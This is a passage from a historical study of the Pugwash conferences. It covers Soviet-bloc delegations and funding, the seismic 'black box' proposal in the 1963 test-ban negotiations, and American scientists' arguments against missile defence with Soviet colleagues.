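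Burkhardt and Steenbeck then wrote a paper on Germany for the conference in Dubrovnik that September. Passages they agreed on alternated with passages in which each gave his own view, mostly close to his government's. Both thought hopes of reunification in the foreseeable future were illusory. Burkhardt criticised Bonn for encouraging the belief that Germany might recover the land it had lost to Poland, while Steenbeck attacked West German rearmament. Burkhardt blamed East German censors for delays in the post. Steenbeck did not come to Dubrovnik, and Rienäcker, a trusted party man, went in his place.

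The West German government had its own doubts about Pugwash. The Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading scientific institution, was wary of being associated with it, especially after some of the society's senior members publicly opposed the government's nuclear weapons policy in 1957. Burkhardt and Kliefoth were not members of the society, which probably gave them more freedom. East German scientists routinely reported to their ruling party, but Kraft could not establish whether either government approved or directed the exchange that led to the joint paper. Officials on both sides discussed the paper, though she leaves open whether it influenced them.

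Screening delegates did not guarantee their loyalty. The physicist Heinz Barwich went to Moscow in 1960 and to Dubrovnik in 1963 as part of the East German delegation. According to research by Paul Maddrell that Kraft cites, Barwich was supplying intelligence to the CIA by 1961, and he defected in 1964.

### China's withdrawal and return

Chinese scientists attended some of the early conferences but stopped coming after 1960. Barrett's *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022) covers their participation from 1955 to 1960. Kraft, drawing on earlier work by Barrett, writes that Beijing decided to withdraw as its relations with Moscow deteriorated and it began its own atomic weapons project. Like Soviet delegates, the Chinese were chosen for political reliability, and officials briefed them before conferences and debriefed them afterwards.

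Chinese scientists stopped attending once their government lost interest, despite their friendships with foreign colleagues. Their withdrawal illustrates a weakness of any dialogue that depends on state permission. The organisers felt their absence keenly at the 1962 London conference, two years before China tested its first nuclear bomb. Chinese scientists returned only in the 1980s, and Beijing hosted the annual conference in 1991.

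### Who paid for the conferences

In the Soviet bloc, the academies of sciences ran the national groups. The Soviet Academy hosted the 1960 Moscow conference, and the Yugoslav Academy sponsored the one in Dubrovnik. Western organisers depended mostly on private donors, who could also make demands. Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis both offered to pay for the first conference, but each wanted to choose the location.

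Eaton's support soon became an embarrassment. He was friendly with Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and wanted to speak at the conferences. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) identifies the last straw as a news agency report of 13 September 1960, in which Eaton said that "his" next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. That was at best part of the reason for choosing Moscow, since Topchiev had proposed it to the Central Committee nearly a year earlier, calling the idea "politically advantageous for us".

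The American scientists broke with Eaton and turned down his money. In *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, Zaidi argues that Eaton was genuinely committed to international peace and shared some of the scientists' beliefs, though historians have usually thought him naive about the Soviet Union. His sincerity would not have solved the scientists' problem, which was that they needed to look independent while Eaton talked about the conferences as though he owned them.

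The break made the American group's finances precarious. In 1964 it spent all but $500 of its income. By October 1965 it had taken in nearly $28,000 and spent about $15,000, and it expected another $5,000 from the Christopher Reynolds Foundation. But it still faced $26,450 in bills, which left it about $9,000 short. Karnofsky reports that the position improved once the Ford Foundation began giving substantial support, at one point about $20,000 a year. At the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000 on hand.

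National groups paid for their own scientists' travel, so a lack of money also limited who could attend, especially from distant countries. Kraft and Sachse link the American group's difficulties to anti-communism, because donors nervous about Pugwash gave to less controversial causes. American politicians could therefore make the meetings harder to hold without forbidding them.

### Whether Pugwash served Soviet propaganda

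As Kraft and colleagues note, critics have called Western scientists who campaigned for arms control "unwitting assets" of Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet files support the critics about Soviet intent. Gromyko saw the propaganda value of Pugwash within weeks of the first conference, and the Academy's instructions confirm that the leadership continued to see it. Petrova's *The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow in the Context of Soviet Cultural Diplomacy* (2025) similarly concludes that the government hoped influential foreigners would go home convinced of its peaceful intentions, and that the Soviet delegates kept to the party's guidelines.

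It is much less clear that the propaganda worked. Petrova found that the central Soviet newspapers gave the Moscow conference only modest coverage, much of it about Eaton's arrival and the participants' praise for Soviet achievements in space, but Lüscher describes a press campaign and a front-page story in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Either way, the audience was mainly domestic. Abroad, Soviet delegates often pressed for things that many Western participants already wanted, above all an end to nuclear tests, so a Western scientist who supported a test ban after a conference had not necessarily been persuaded by Topchiev.

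The Continuing Committee also resisted Soviet-bloc influence when it became too obvious. In 1965 Pugwash set up a study group on European security, which brought East and West Germans together and met eight times. The committee closed it in 1968, partly because East Europeans had gradually come to dominate it.

The best reply to the propaganda charge is that delegates without political backing would have had little access to the Soviet leadership. Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended several conferences, recalled that the Soviet participants always represented their government's positions. He thought this was basically an advantage, because they could take what they heard directly to people in power. Topchiev made a similar argument in 1958, after he read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev at Kitzbühel. Some Western scientists objected, taking it as proof that the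 Soviet scientists merely repeated the official line. By his own account, he persuaded them that it was evidence of scientists' influence on the government.

That reply is convincing about access. State backing gave Topchiev a way to deliver Szilard's arguments, and similar access mattered again when Soviet leaders considered limits on missile defence. But the same backing gave him reasons to soften or denounce those arguments when delivering them. For the early conferences, the files are good evidence of who approved a delegate, what he was required to say and which papers he sent to his superiors. They contain very little about private conversations, where he might have said something else, and they rarely show what leaders thought of the reports they received.

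The archives are also mostly about people the state was willing to send. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Lüscher credits him with influencing, from inside the weapons programme, the decision to suspend Soviet tests in March 1958. He later became a dissident and wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026) treats the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of dialogue at Pugwash. He wrote the second letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but it did not reach the West until months after the meeting.

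## What negotiating records show about scientists and the 1963 test ban

Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of September 1962 is direct evidence of a Soviet leader's reaction to a Pugwash proposal on nuclear testing. He wrote that he had heard of the idea from the latest conference and would accept it. Ten months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The proposal was about underground tests, which the treaty does not cover, so the letter does not show that the proposal led to the treaty.

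### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the open air is hard to hide. It sends out sound waves and a radio pulse that distant instruments can detect, and it scatters radioactive debris, the only certain proof that an explosion was nuclear. A test deep underground traps the debris in the rock. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* notes that such a test can initially be detected only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

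In 1958 Western seismologists trusted only one method of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every station should be a push. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. If any station records a pull first, the event was an earthquake. If every station records a push, the event could still be an earthquake, because the stations may all lie on the pushing side. The method can therefore rule out a bomb test, but proving that one took place requires someone to visit the site and look for radioactivity.

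Small seismic events are the hardest to identify. Background noise in the ground can hide a faint first movement even when the larger waves that follow are clear. Seismologists then know that something happened, and roughly where, but not whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, so a country secretly testing a small bomb would have many natural events to hide it among.

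### The 1958 Conference of Experts

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and Khrushchev agreed to have scientists study how to monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August as the Conference of Experts. A month later, the Pugwash participants cited the agreement reached there in their Vienna Declaration.

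The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts was an official meeting, unlike a Pugwash conference. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, drew on its transcripts and on interviews with most of the American participants. They found that the American scientists had almost no instructions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told them to treat the work as purely technical, whereas the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat. But the scientists had to decide how small an explosion the monitoring system should detect. That depended on how much risk the US government would accept, which nobody in Washington had told them.

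They also had very little data. Only one underground nuclear explosion was available to work from, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, set off in Nevada in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) From that single case they had to estimate the signals from bombs of every other size. The conference considered three systems:

| System | Control posts | Estimated performance against underground tests |
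|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, would identify 5 per cent of 1-kiloton tests, 50 per cent of 5-kiloton tests and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton tests |
| Calculation by two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter | About 650 | Would identify 90 per cent of 1-kiloton tests |
| Compromise presented by the British physicist William Penney | About 170 on land, plus several ships | Would recognise as natural about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test, but few as weak as a 1-kiloton test |

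James Fisk, who led the Western scientists, suggested a report that described all three systems with their strengths and weaknesses. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, would accept only a report that recommended one. Fisk tried hard to find out whether Washington could accept the risks of Penney's system and got no answer. The two sides adopted the system anyway on 11 August. Their report called for about thirty people at each post. It estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes would still be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. It allowed an international body to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event, but did not settle how many inspections there would be or how they would work.

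For the next three years diplomats negotiated on the basis of 170 to 180 control posts, though the figure soon became a problem. No Pugwash conference's influence on the test ban talks is as easy to document.

### New tests and the muffled bomb

Two months after the conference, American scientists set off a small nuclear device under a Nevada mesa. Time magazine reported that such explosions proved far harder to detect than the United States had supposed, and that Soviet negotiators refused for months to hear the new evidence. A bomb that makes a weaker signal than expected has to be distinguished from weaker earthquakes, which are much more common. The same 170 posts would therefore leave more events unexplained, and more inspections would be needed.

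The second setback was the theory that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a very large cavity, the same bomb mostly heats and compresses the air. If the pressure on the walls is low enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and much less energy leaves as a seismic wave. Physicists call this decoupling. In 1958 the American physicist Hans Bethe had given the Geneva experts a paper arguing that decoupling would not work, but American theorists later concluded that it could. If a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, a 20-kiloton test, which even the smallest of the three networks would probably have identified, would look like a 2-kiloton one.

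Nobody had tried decoupling with a nuclear bomb, and the United States wanted to include nuclear explosions in a research programme on detection called Vela. To show that these would not be disguised weapons tests, it offered in July 1960 to put outdated bombs into a common pool and let Soviet and British scientists examine their insides. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, called this a step forward but would not contribute any Soviet bombs, and he had already ruled out decoupled shots. The nuclear experiments did not go ahead. Jacobson and Stein thought that the Soviet scientists could not contemplate an experiment that might prove that some explosions could not be policed without radical changes to what the two sides had agreed.

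They also observed that proving an international agreement wrong is different from proving a scientific paper wrong. The Soviet government treated the scientists' estimates as a bargain, and it had no reason to reopen that bargain if the result would be more foreigners on its territory.

### The black boxes

Pugwash held two conferences in England in the late summer of 1962. About fifty people attended the ninth, in Cambridge from 25 to 30 August, and roughly 200 attended the tenth, which opened in London three days later. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) reported that everyone who went to both found the smaller one much more useful. But at the larger one, three Americans (David Inglis, Richard Leghorn and Alexander Rich) and three Soviets (Lev Artsimovich, Yuri Riznichenko and Igor Tamm) signed a statement proposing sealed, automatic seismic stations, which people soon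 called "black boxes".

The stations would have no staff. The host country would hand over the sealed instruments at intervals, and an international body would read the records. A technician who switches a few wires on a seismograph can make a push look like a pull, and so make a bomb look like an earthquake. The Western scientists at Geneva in 1958 had therefore refused to rely on stations run entirely by the country they were watching, while the Soviet government disliked having foreign staff. With sealed boxes, neither side had to give way. The six signatories thought that with enough boxes an international commission would have to ask for "very few on-site inspections", which implied that it would still need some.

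Khrushchev took up the idea within three weeks. In his letter of 28 September, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), he described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men" and offered to allow two or three stations in the earthquake zones of each nuclear power, with others near their borders. He had heard that very prominent American scientists approved of the plan, and added, "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement." Kennedy read parts of the letter aloud to his advisers the next day, according to the transcript of a White House tape, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, 1962).

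Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, was friendly but cautious. He called the suggestions interesting, but his own scientists had told him that two or three stations were far too few and that some events would need inspection even with more stations.

The Soviet delegation in Geneva first officially raised the boxes, rather obliquely, on 3 December. A week later it named three sites. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy again, offering three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. The inspections were new, but he had accepted the boxes nearly three months earlier. Kennedy objected in his published reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the three sites all lay outside the most active earthquake zones, so boxes there would help to detect events but would do much less to show which were earthquakes. He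 wanted several near Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and several near Tashkent, in Central Asia. He also pointed out that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

It is hard to say whose idea the boxes were. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Penney and Edward Bullard. Kennedy went along with this in October, but in December he wrote that he had been told the idea was Soviet. According to Jacobson and Stein, Western officials thought Khrushchev was simply mistaken. The Federation of American Scientists recalled in its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962) that the United States had itself suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations, as a supplement to staffed ones. The conference therefore probably revived an existing idea.

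The signatories may have started on it in Cambridge. Donald Brennan's *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963) lists Penney, Bullard, Leghorn and all three Soviets among the participants there. Brennan did not mention the boxes, but he recorded only his own private conversations.

The origin of the idea matters because Moscow closely supervised its delegates. If the three Soviets heard the idea in England and took it home, Pugwash gave Khrushchev a new idea. If they arrived with permission to suggest it, he was accepting a proposal his own government had sent out to be tested, and he learned that some Americans liked it. His September letter is consistent with both accounts.

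### How many inspections

The Soviet government was willing to accept three inspections a year until November 1961, when it withdrew the offer and maintained that none were necessary. In the autumn of 1962 the Americans were still asking for at least twelve.

In late October Jerome Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, met privately in Washington with Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash. By Jacobson and Stein's account, Wiesner wanted to get the talks moving. He told Fedorov he was confident that Washington could reduce its demand if Moscow returned to its earlier position and accepted a small number of inspections. An American would have taken this as an offer to go somewhat below twelve inspections. But the earlier Soviet position was three, so a Soviet listener could easily have concluded that three would be enough.

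Other Americans were using similar language. Some at the London conference had said privately that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. On 30 October Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States had a small number in mind. Khrushchev wrote in December that Dean had said two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had never given any figure except eight to ten.

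Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, the editor who carried messages between the two leaders, that he had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Dean Rusk noted a slightly different version that Cousins had heard in Moscow. A man named Zhukov claimed that Wiesner had told him personally that two or three inspections would be enough, and said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". In an interview recorded by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, another speaker reported hearing second-hand that George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, had given the Soviets the same impression, perhaps at a Pugwash meeting.

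These accounts differ on who told whom, and Khrushchev had an obvious motive to blame the Americans, but some misunderstanding probably occurred. Western delegates at Geneva flatly denied the Soviet account of Dean's conversations but not the account of Wiesner's, and some American officials conceded that the Soviets might honestly have misunderstood.

The scientists could not have settled the number of inspections by themselves, because seismology did not determine it. According to congressional hearings in March 1963, summarised in the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963), the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4. National stations could definitely identify 20 and had some evidence that another 75 were natural, which left 75 unidentified. Witnesses thought that black boxes would improve identification by anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent. By then research had shown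 that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled a bomb of a given size than seismologists had feared, and the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections.

If five of the 75 unidentified events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have about a 19 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better, since geography and intelligence would rule out many sites. Whether 19 per cent is enough to deter a cheat is a matter of judgement. William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, added that a country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year, so a quota of three would leave it only one for most of the year.

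The misunderstanding may not have prevented a complete ban. In talks in January 1963 the two sides exchanged lists of more than seventy seismic stations each and agreed on three sites in each country for black boxes, although the Americans wanted at least seven on Soviet soil. But the Soviet negotiators would not discuss how inspectors would travel or how large an area they could search until Washington accepted their number of inspections. The following month, according to *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Office of the Historian), Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that limited inspections to two or three and made them "invitational", so a country suspected of testing could refuse them and a higher limit would have been of little use.

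### A treaty without inspectors

The treaty that the three governments initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 avoided all these problems by leaving out underground tests. Each country could watch for explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no control posts, sealed boxes or inspectors.

This solution was older than the black boxes. At the Geneva disarmament conference on 25 July 1962, Brazil suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and in space. On 27 August, about a week before the London Pugwash conference, the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties. One banned all tests and provided for an international commission and inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no international controls. A month later, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and agreed that monitoring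 those three environments was no longer in dispute. But he objected that countries could go on developing weapons underground, and he would sign a partial treaty only if everyone suspended underground tests while talks continued. He proposed a five-year suspension. Kennedy refused, and the 1963 treaty contains no such suspension. The important change between September 1962 and July 1963 was therefore that Khrushchev dropped his demand to suspend underground tests, a condition unrelated to seismographs.

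More than 1,500 underground tests took place in the three decades after the test ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor them about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963. But talks on a complete ban stalled under Leonid Brezhnev, and American scientists did not get seismic stations near the main Soviet test site until 1986.

### Cuba, fallout and the leaders' aims

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war, is the most popular explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, but it explains only part of it. Jacobson and Stein reported that most analysts considered the crisis an important cause of the treaty, and perhaps the most important. Khrushchev himself wrote in December that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of testing. The crisis may well explain why he offered inspections again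 that month, but it cannot explain why he had accepted the black boxes a month before its climax. The talks were deadlocked again by the end of January, so the crisis was not enough by itself to bring agreement.

Protest over fallout better explains the treaty's form. In his October message, Kennedy argued for a partial ban because tests in the air, in space and under water were the ones that increased fallout and alarmed people everywhere. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner recalled that protest groups made Kennedy aware of the health hazard daily, though Kennedy was also very worried about nuclear war. Wiesner was speaking more than twenty years later, but the message dates from the time. The protests explain the treaty's date less well, because people had been alarmed about fallout since the Bravo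 test of 1954.

By 1963 the two governments also had less to lose from a test ban. They had set off more nuclear explosions in 1962 than in any earlier year, and Jacobson and Stein found that both were losing interest in atmospheric tests because they were learning less and less from them. Kennedy had campaigned on a promise to negotiate vigorously for a ban, but he faced strong resistance in Congress to a complete one. Senator Thomas Dodd, who had attacked the Pugwash scientists in 1961, now dismissed the proposed inspection system as a hollow shell. Khrushchev told Cousins that he could not make another concession on inspections because of opponents at home and in China. A partial treaty let both leaders avoid these disputes. Kennedy had preferred a complete ban, and Wiesner remembered him as very disappointed that he could not get one.

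McMaster University's claim that Pugwash played a "crucial role" in negotiating the 1963 treaty is too strong. The letters show that a proposal endorsed at a Pugwash conference reached Khrushchev within three weeks, and that it led him to offer to allow monitoring equipment, the "black boxes", on Soviet territory. Very few claims about scientists' influence are so well documented. But this happened in the negotiations for a complete ban, which failed. No known document connects the black boxes with Khrushchev's decision the following summer to sign a partial treaty, and the Western governments had already drafted one before the six scientists signed their statement. The black box proposal may have helped indirectly by keeping Khrushchev and Kennedy writing to each other about testing in the autumn of 1962. The private talk about inspections may equally have done harm by leading Khrushchev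 to expect a bargain that Kennedy had never offered.

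## How American scientists argued against missile defence with Soviet colleagues

In January 1964 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group at Pugwash, told three Americans that their case against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) was crazy. By October 1969 he was publicly arguing against ABMs at a conference in the Soviet Union. Many accounts of Pugwash treat this as its clearest success in changing someone's mind. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, though the Americans also kept a detailed record of one meeting.

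### The case against missile defence

The American scientists argued that missile defence would worsen the arms race, because a country adds weapons when its rival builds ABMs. The country could cancel the effect of the defence for less than its rival had spent, either with more warheads or with decoys, which are light dummies that radar cannot distinguish from real warheads. The scientists also expected the country to add more weapons than it needed. New missiles took about five years to build and install, so planners had to guess how good the defence would be by then, and cautious planners would overestimate it. Both countries would end up with more weapons without being any safer.

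This argument depends on the comparison of costs. If stopping a warhead were cheaper than adding one, the defender could win the race.

The argument about crises applies even to a modest defence that a full attack would overwhelm, because the defence might still stop most of the missiles the other side had left after a first strike. Each government would then suffer less by striking first than by waiting, and each would know that the other had the same incentive.

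The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, one of the three Americans of 1964, thought that defending a missile base was stabilising but defending a large city was destabilising. Interceptors at a missile base protect the means of retaliation, so they make a first strike less attractive.

### A worked example

Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and country B builds 300 interceptors, each with a two-in-three chance of destroying the warhead it is fired at. These numbers are invented, and the results are averages.

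| Attack by A | Warheads arriving | Stopped | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, before B has a defence | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full attack against the defence | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Full attack after A adds 200 warheads | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Retaliation after B destroys 80 per cent of A's 1,000 | 200 | 156 | 44 |
| Retaliation after B destroys 80 per cent of a force of 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

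In a full attack, B fires one interceptor at each of 300 warheads and stops 200 of them. B then has no interceptors left, so A needs only 200 extra warheads to do as much damage as before. A spends less than B if a warhead costs less than one and a half times as much as an interceptor. Decoys might be cheaper still. If A sent one good decoy with each of its original 1,000 warheads, B would waste half its interceptors on decoys and about 900 warheads would land.

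But A does not know that the interceptors miss a third of the time. If it cautiously assumes that they never miss, it adds 300 warheads, and 1,100 would land. B has paid for a defence and would suffer more damage than if it had built nothing.

If B strikes first and leaves A with 200 warheads, B has enough interceptors to fire one at each and a second at half of them, and only about 44 get through. The defence that stopped a fifth of the full attack stops almost four-fifths of the retaliation. To land 200 warheads after a first strike, as it could before B had the defence, A would need 400 to survive. If B could still destroy 80 per cent of a larger force, A would have to start with 2,000. B would then see its rival double its arsenal, even though A wants the extra warheads only for retaliation.

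American planners responded to Soviet missile defences by targeting them. *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (Unredacted, 2017) reports that American war plans called for massive attacks on ABM systems as an opening move.

### Why defence seemed harmless or moral

Most people at first think this argument against missile defence must be wrong, because an interceptor kills nobody and, if war comes, each warhead it stops saves lives. Rotblat recalled that the Soviet scientists saw ABMs almost simply as a moral issue, because they wanted to defend their people (Spencer 1994, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*).

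They put this view to the Americans in December 1967, when SADS met in Moscow. According to the American record of the meeting, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the Leningrad academician Aleksandr Shchukin maintained that improving one's defences was perfectly moral at any level of armaments. Millionshchikov said that memories of the destruction of the Second World War were too vivid for Soviet scientists to propose a ban on defences to the public, "let alone to ourselves".

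The Americans did not dispute the wish to save lives, but their argument depended on a prediction that the other side would add enough weapons to cancel the defence. Anatoly Blagonravov, a Soviet rocket specialist, partly doubted this. He argued that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy and reliability of missiles whether or not anyone built defences, though he conceded that defences could affect the number of missiles. Two days earlier, George Rathjens, an American arms control specialist, had told the Soviets that the United States was already responding to their ABMs by developing missiles with several warheads each, including the submarine-launched Poseidon. He allowed that it might be overreacting. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, pointed out that because such missiles could do more damage than those with single warheads, the other side might take them for first-strike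 weapons.

The Soviet scientists also had a more practical objection to banning defences alone. In 1964 the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. Such a ban would have preserved that advantage and stopped the Soviet Union from building defences that might reduce it.

### The breakfast at Udaipur

The twelfth Pugwash conference met in late January 1964 at Udaipur, in north-western India. Carl Kaysen, Ruina and Gell-Mann wrote the American paper, which warned of the dangers of deploying ABMs around cities. Kaysen had just stepped down as deputy to the president's national security adviser, and Ruina had directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The three showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before anyone else, as a courtesy.

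Gell-Mann described the Soviet response in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, an interview recorded in 1997. After the two groups had eaten breakfast in silence, Millionshchikov quoted Niels Bohr's remark that, in physics at the time, a theory had to be crazy to be correct. He said the American paper amply met this requirement because it was "completely crazy". He told the Americans that people in Moscow recognised him from his pictures and asked what Soviet scientists could do about American missiles, and that he promised them a defence. If the government took the Americans' advice, he said, it would not get a single vote at the next election. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly, since Soviet voters had no choice of candidates.

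According to Gell-Mann, most of the other Soviet delegates were afraid to speak. In front of them, Millionshchikov might have defended official policy whatever he thought of the paper.

The Soviet government had also heard the idea from an American official. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch on 16 January with William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency. Foster told him that both countries could give up building large ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Kaysen, Ruina and Gell-Mann were therefore not revealing a secret. In *Pugwash meeting in India*, Gell-Mann remembered the conference as a sort of informal negotiating forum, attended by American officials and by others who had left office days before.

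### Moscow, December 1967

SADS held its first meeting that June, but the war in Vietnam soon made such gatherings hard to arrange. The National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) includes an intelligence report on Millionshchikov's efforts to end the delay. In late 1966 he thought he could invite a group of Americans to Moscow to discuss missiles, but he failed to get clearance. The following June he said that the talks were urgent. Approval for a September meeting came too late for the Americans to travel. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB man who had attended the first Pugwash conference as an interpreter, told them the approval had come "from the top".

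In a short comment attached to the report, the CIA wrote that Soviet scientists had on balance favoured both arms control talks and an effort to head off an ABM race throughout 1967, and that some had named the Soviet military as their biggest obstacle. The comment was preliminary and informal, but the CIA wrote it at the time, and it concerns several scientists. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista describes the same dispute surfacing publicly at a 1967 Pugwash conference, where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs and a Soviet military official argued against them. The disagreement was probably real, since Moscow is unlikely to have instructed its delegates to contradict each other.

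To prepare for the December meeting, the Americans met officials from the State Department and the disarmament agency on 5 December. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of "the Russian studies group" thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government into official talks.

Seven Americans and ten Soviet academicians and specialists met from 28 to 30 December at the House of Scientists, while several other Soviets sat at the back without taking part. Paul Doty opened by explaining how each side's precautions alarmed the other. Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet, which turns only forwards. He also explained that the US government had announced a "thin" ABM system, which could stop a small Chinese attack but not a Soviet one, and that its American opponents found it hard to argue against while the Soviet Union was building its own. So the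 American scientists had a political reason to persuade their Soviet colleagues, as well as believing the argument themselves.

Jerome Wiesner extended the case to disarmament. He had once suggested that each side keep only one or two hundred missiles, a "minimum deterrent". At that level even a small defence could stop much of a retaliatory attack, so he thought building one would be extremely unsettling. He thought a defence would be useful only when both sides had given up nuclear weapons altogether, because it could stop the few that a cheat had hidden. Shchukin raised a good objection to the thin system. He said that if it was too weak to affect the balance between attack and defence, it was a "cobweb" that protected nobody. The Americans never really answered him. Wiesner said that as an engineer he would much rather work on confusing a defence than on building one.

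At the meeting, Millionshchikov recalled that when Ruina proposed banning defences in 1964, the Soviet side had not thought the idea worth analysing, because one could not limit defence without limiting offence. He now noticed "a certain shift" in the Americans' views and was very satisfied with it. Shchukin and the historian Vladimir Khvostov also welcomed the change. In a memorandum for the meeting, Wiesner acknowledged that Americans had earlier proposed to prohibit defences alone, that the Soviets had preferred to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, and that the Americans now agreed with the Soviets.

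Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, writes that the Americans radically changed Moscow's position on ABMs and that their approach to arms control had been quite alien to the Soviets. The exchanges in December 1967 look more like a trade. The Americans had accepted that any agreement must cover offensive missiles, and the Soviets put ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin" on the agenda. But Millionshchikov said it was too early to take these questions to his government, because its leaders would examine him like a student and he did not yet have the answers.

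### When Millionshchikov changed his mind

The earliest date comes from Gell-Mann, in another recording for Web of Stories. In the summer of 1964, he was working alone in the cafeteria at a physics conference in Dubna, a research town north of Moscow, when he saw Millionshchikov going from table to table. Millionshchikov did not work on particle physics and had no particular role at the conference. He reminded Gell-Mann of the paper he had called crazy, said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and left. Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had come to Dubna only to tell him this.

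British Pugwash also favours 1964. It reports that Millionshchikov later recorded privately changing his mind during a Pugwash meeting that year. Evangelista found two American scientists who had met him before and after the change. They suggested that informal meetings with Americans in between had made him more sympathetic.

Rotblat remembered Millionshchikov changing his mind more slowly. In his interview with Spencer, he said that the Americans did not convince Millionshchikov in India. At Venice the next year, Millionshchikov asked for more detail about how ABMs would affect the arms race, and he accepted the American position completely only "a little later". Rotblat believed that Millionshchikov had been putting the Americans' case to the generals in Moscow and the generals' case to the Americans at Pugwash to find out how they would answer it.

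These accounts describe different changes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Calling an argument "not so crazy" means admitting that it deserves attention. By December 1967 Millionshchikov was willing to discuss limits on ABMs as long as offensive missiles were included. In October 1969, at Sochi on the Black Sea, he publicly opposed ABMs. His public opposition is the weakest evidence of his private opinion, because the two governments were about to open the SALT talks on limiting strategic weapons and the subject had become less dangerous for a Soviet scientist.

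The witnesses are only partly reliable. Speaking thirty years later, Rotblat wrongly dated the Indian meeting to 1965 and Millionshchikov's death to 1982 (he died in 1973), but he got the order of the meetings right. Gell-Mann and Rotblat's accounts of the original rejection agree with what Millionshchikov himself said in 1967, less than four years after the event, so we can be confident that it happened. We can also be fairly confident that Millionshchikov later took the American argument more seriously.

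It is much harder to say why. Rotblat did not hear what Millionshchikov told the generals, but inferred it from the questions Millionshchikov brought back. In the encounter at Dubna, Millionshchikov may have been admitting that he had been wrong, or he may have been delivering a message for someone else. Gell-Mann took the encounter as a sign that somebody had got the idea into the Soviet establishment.

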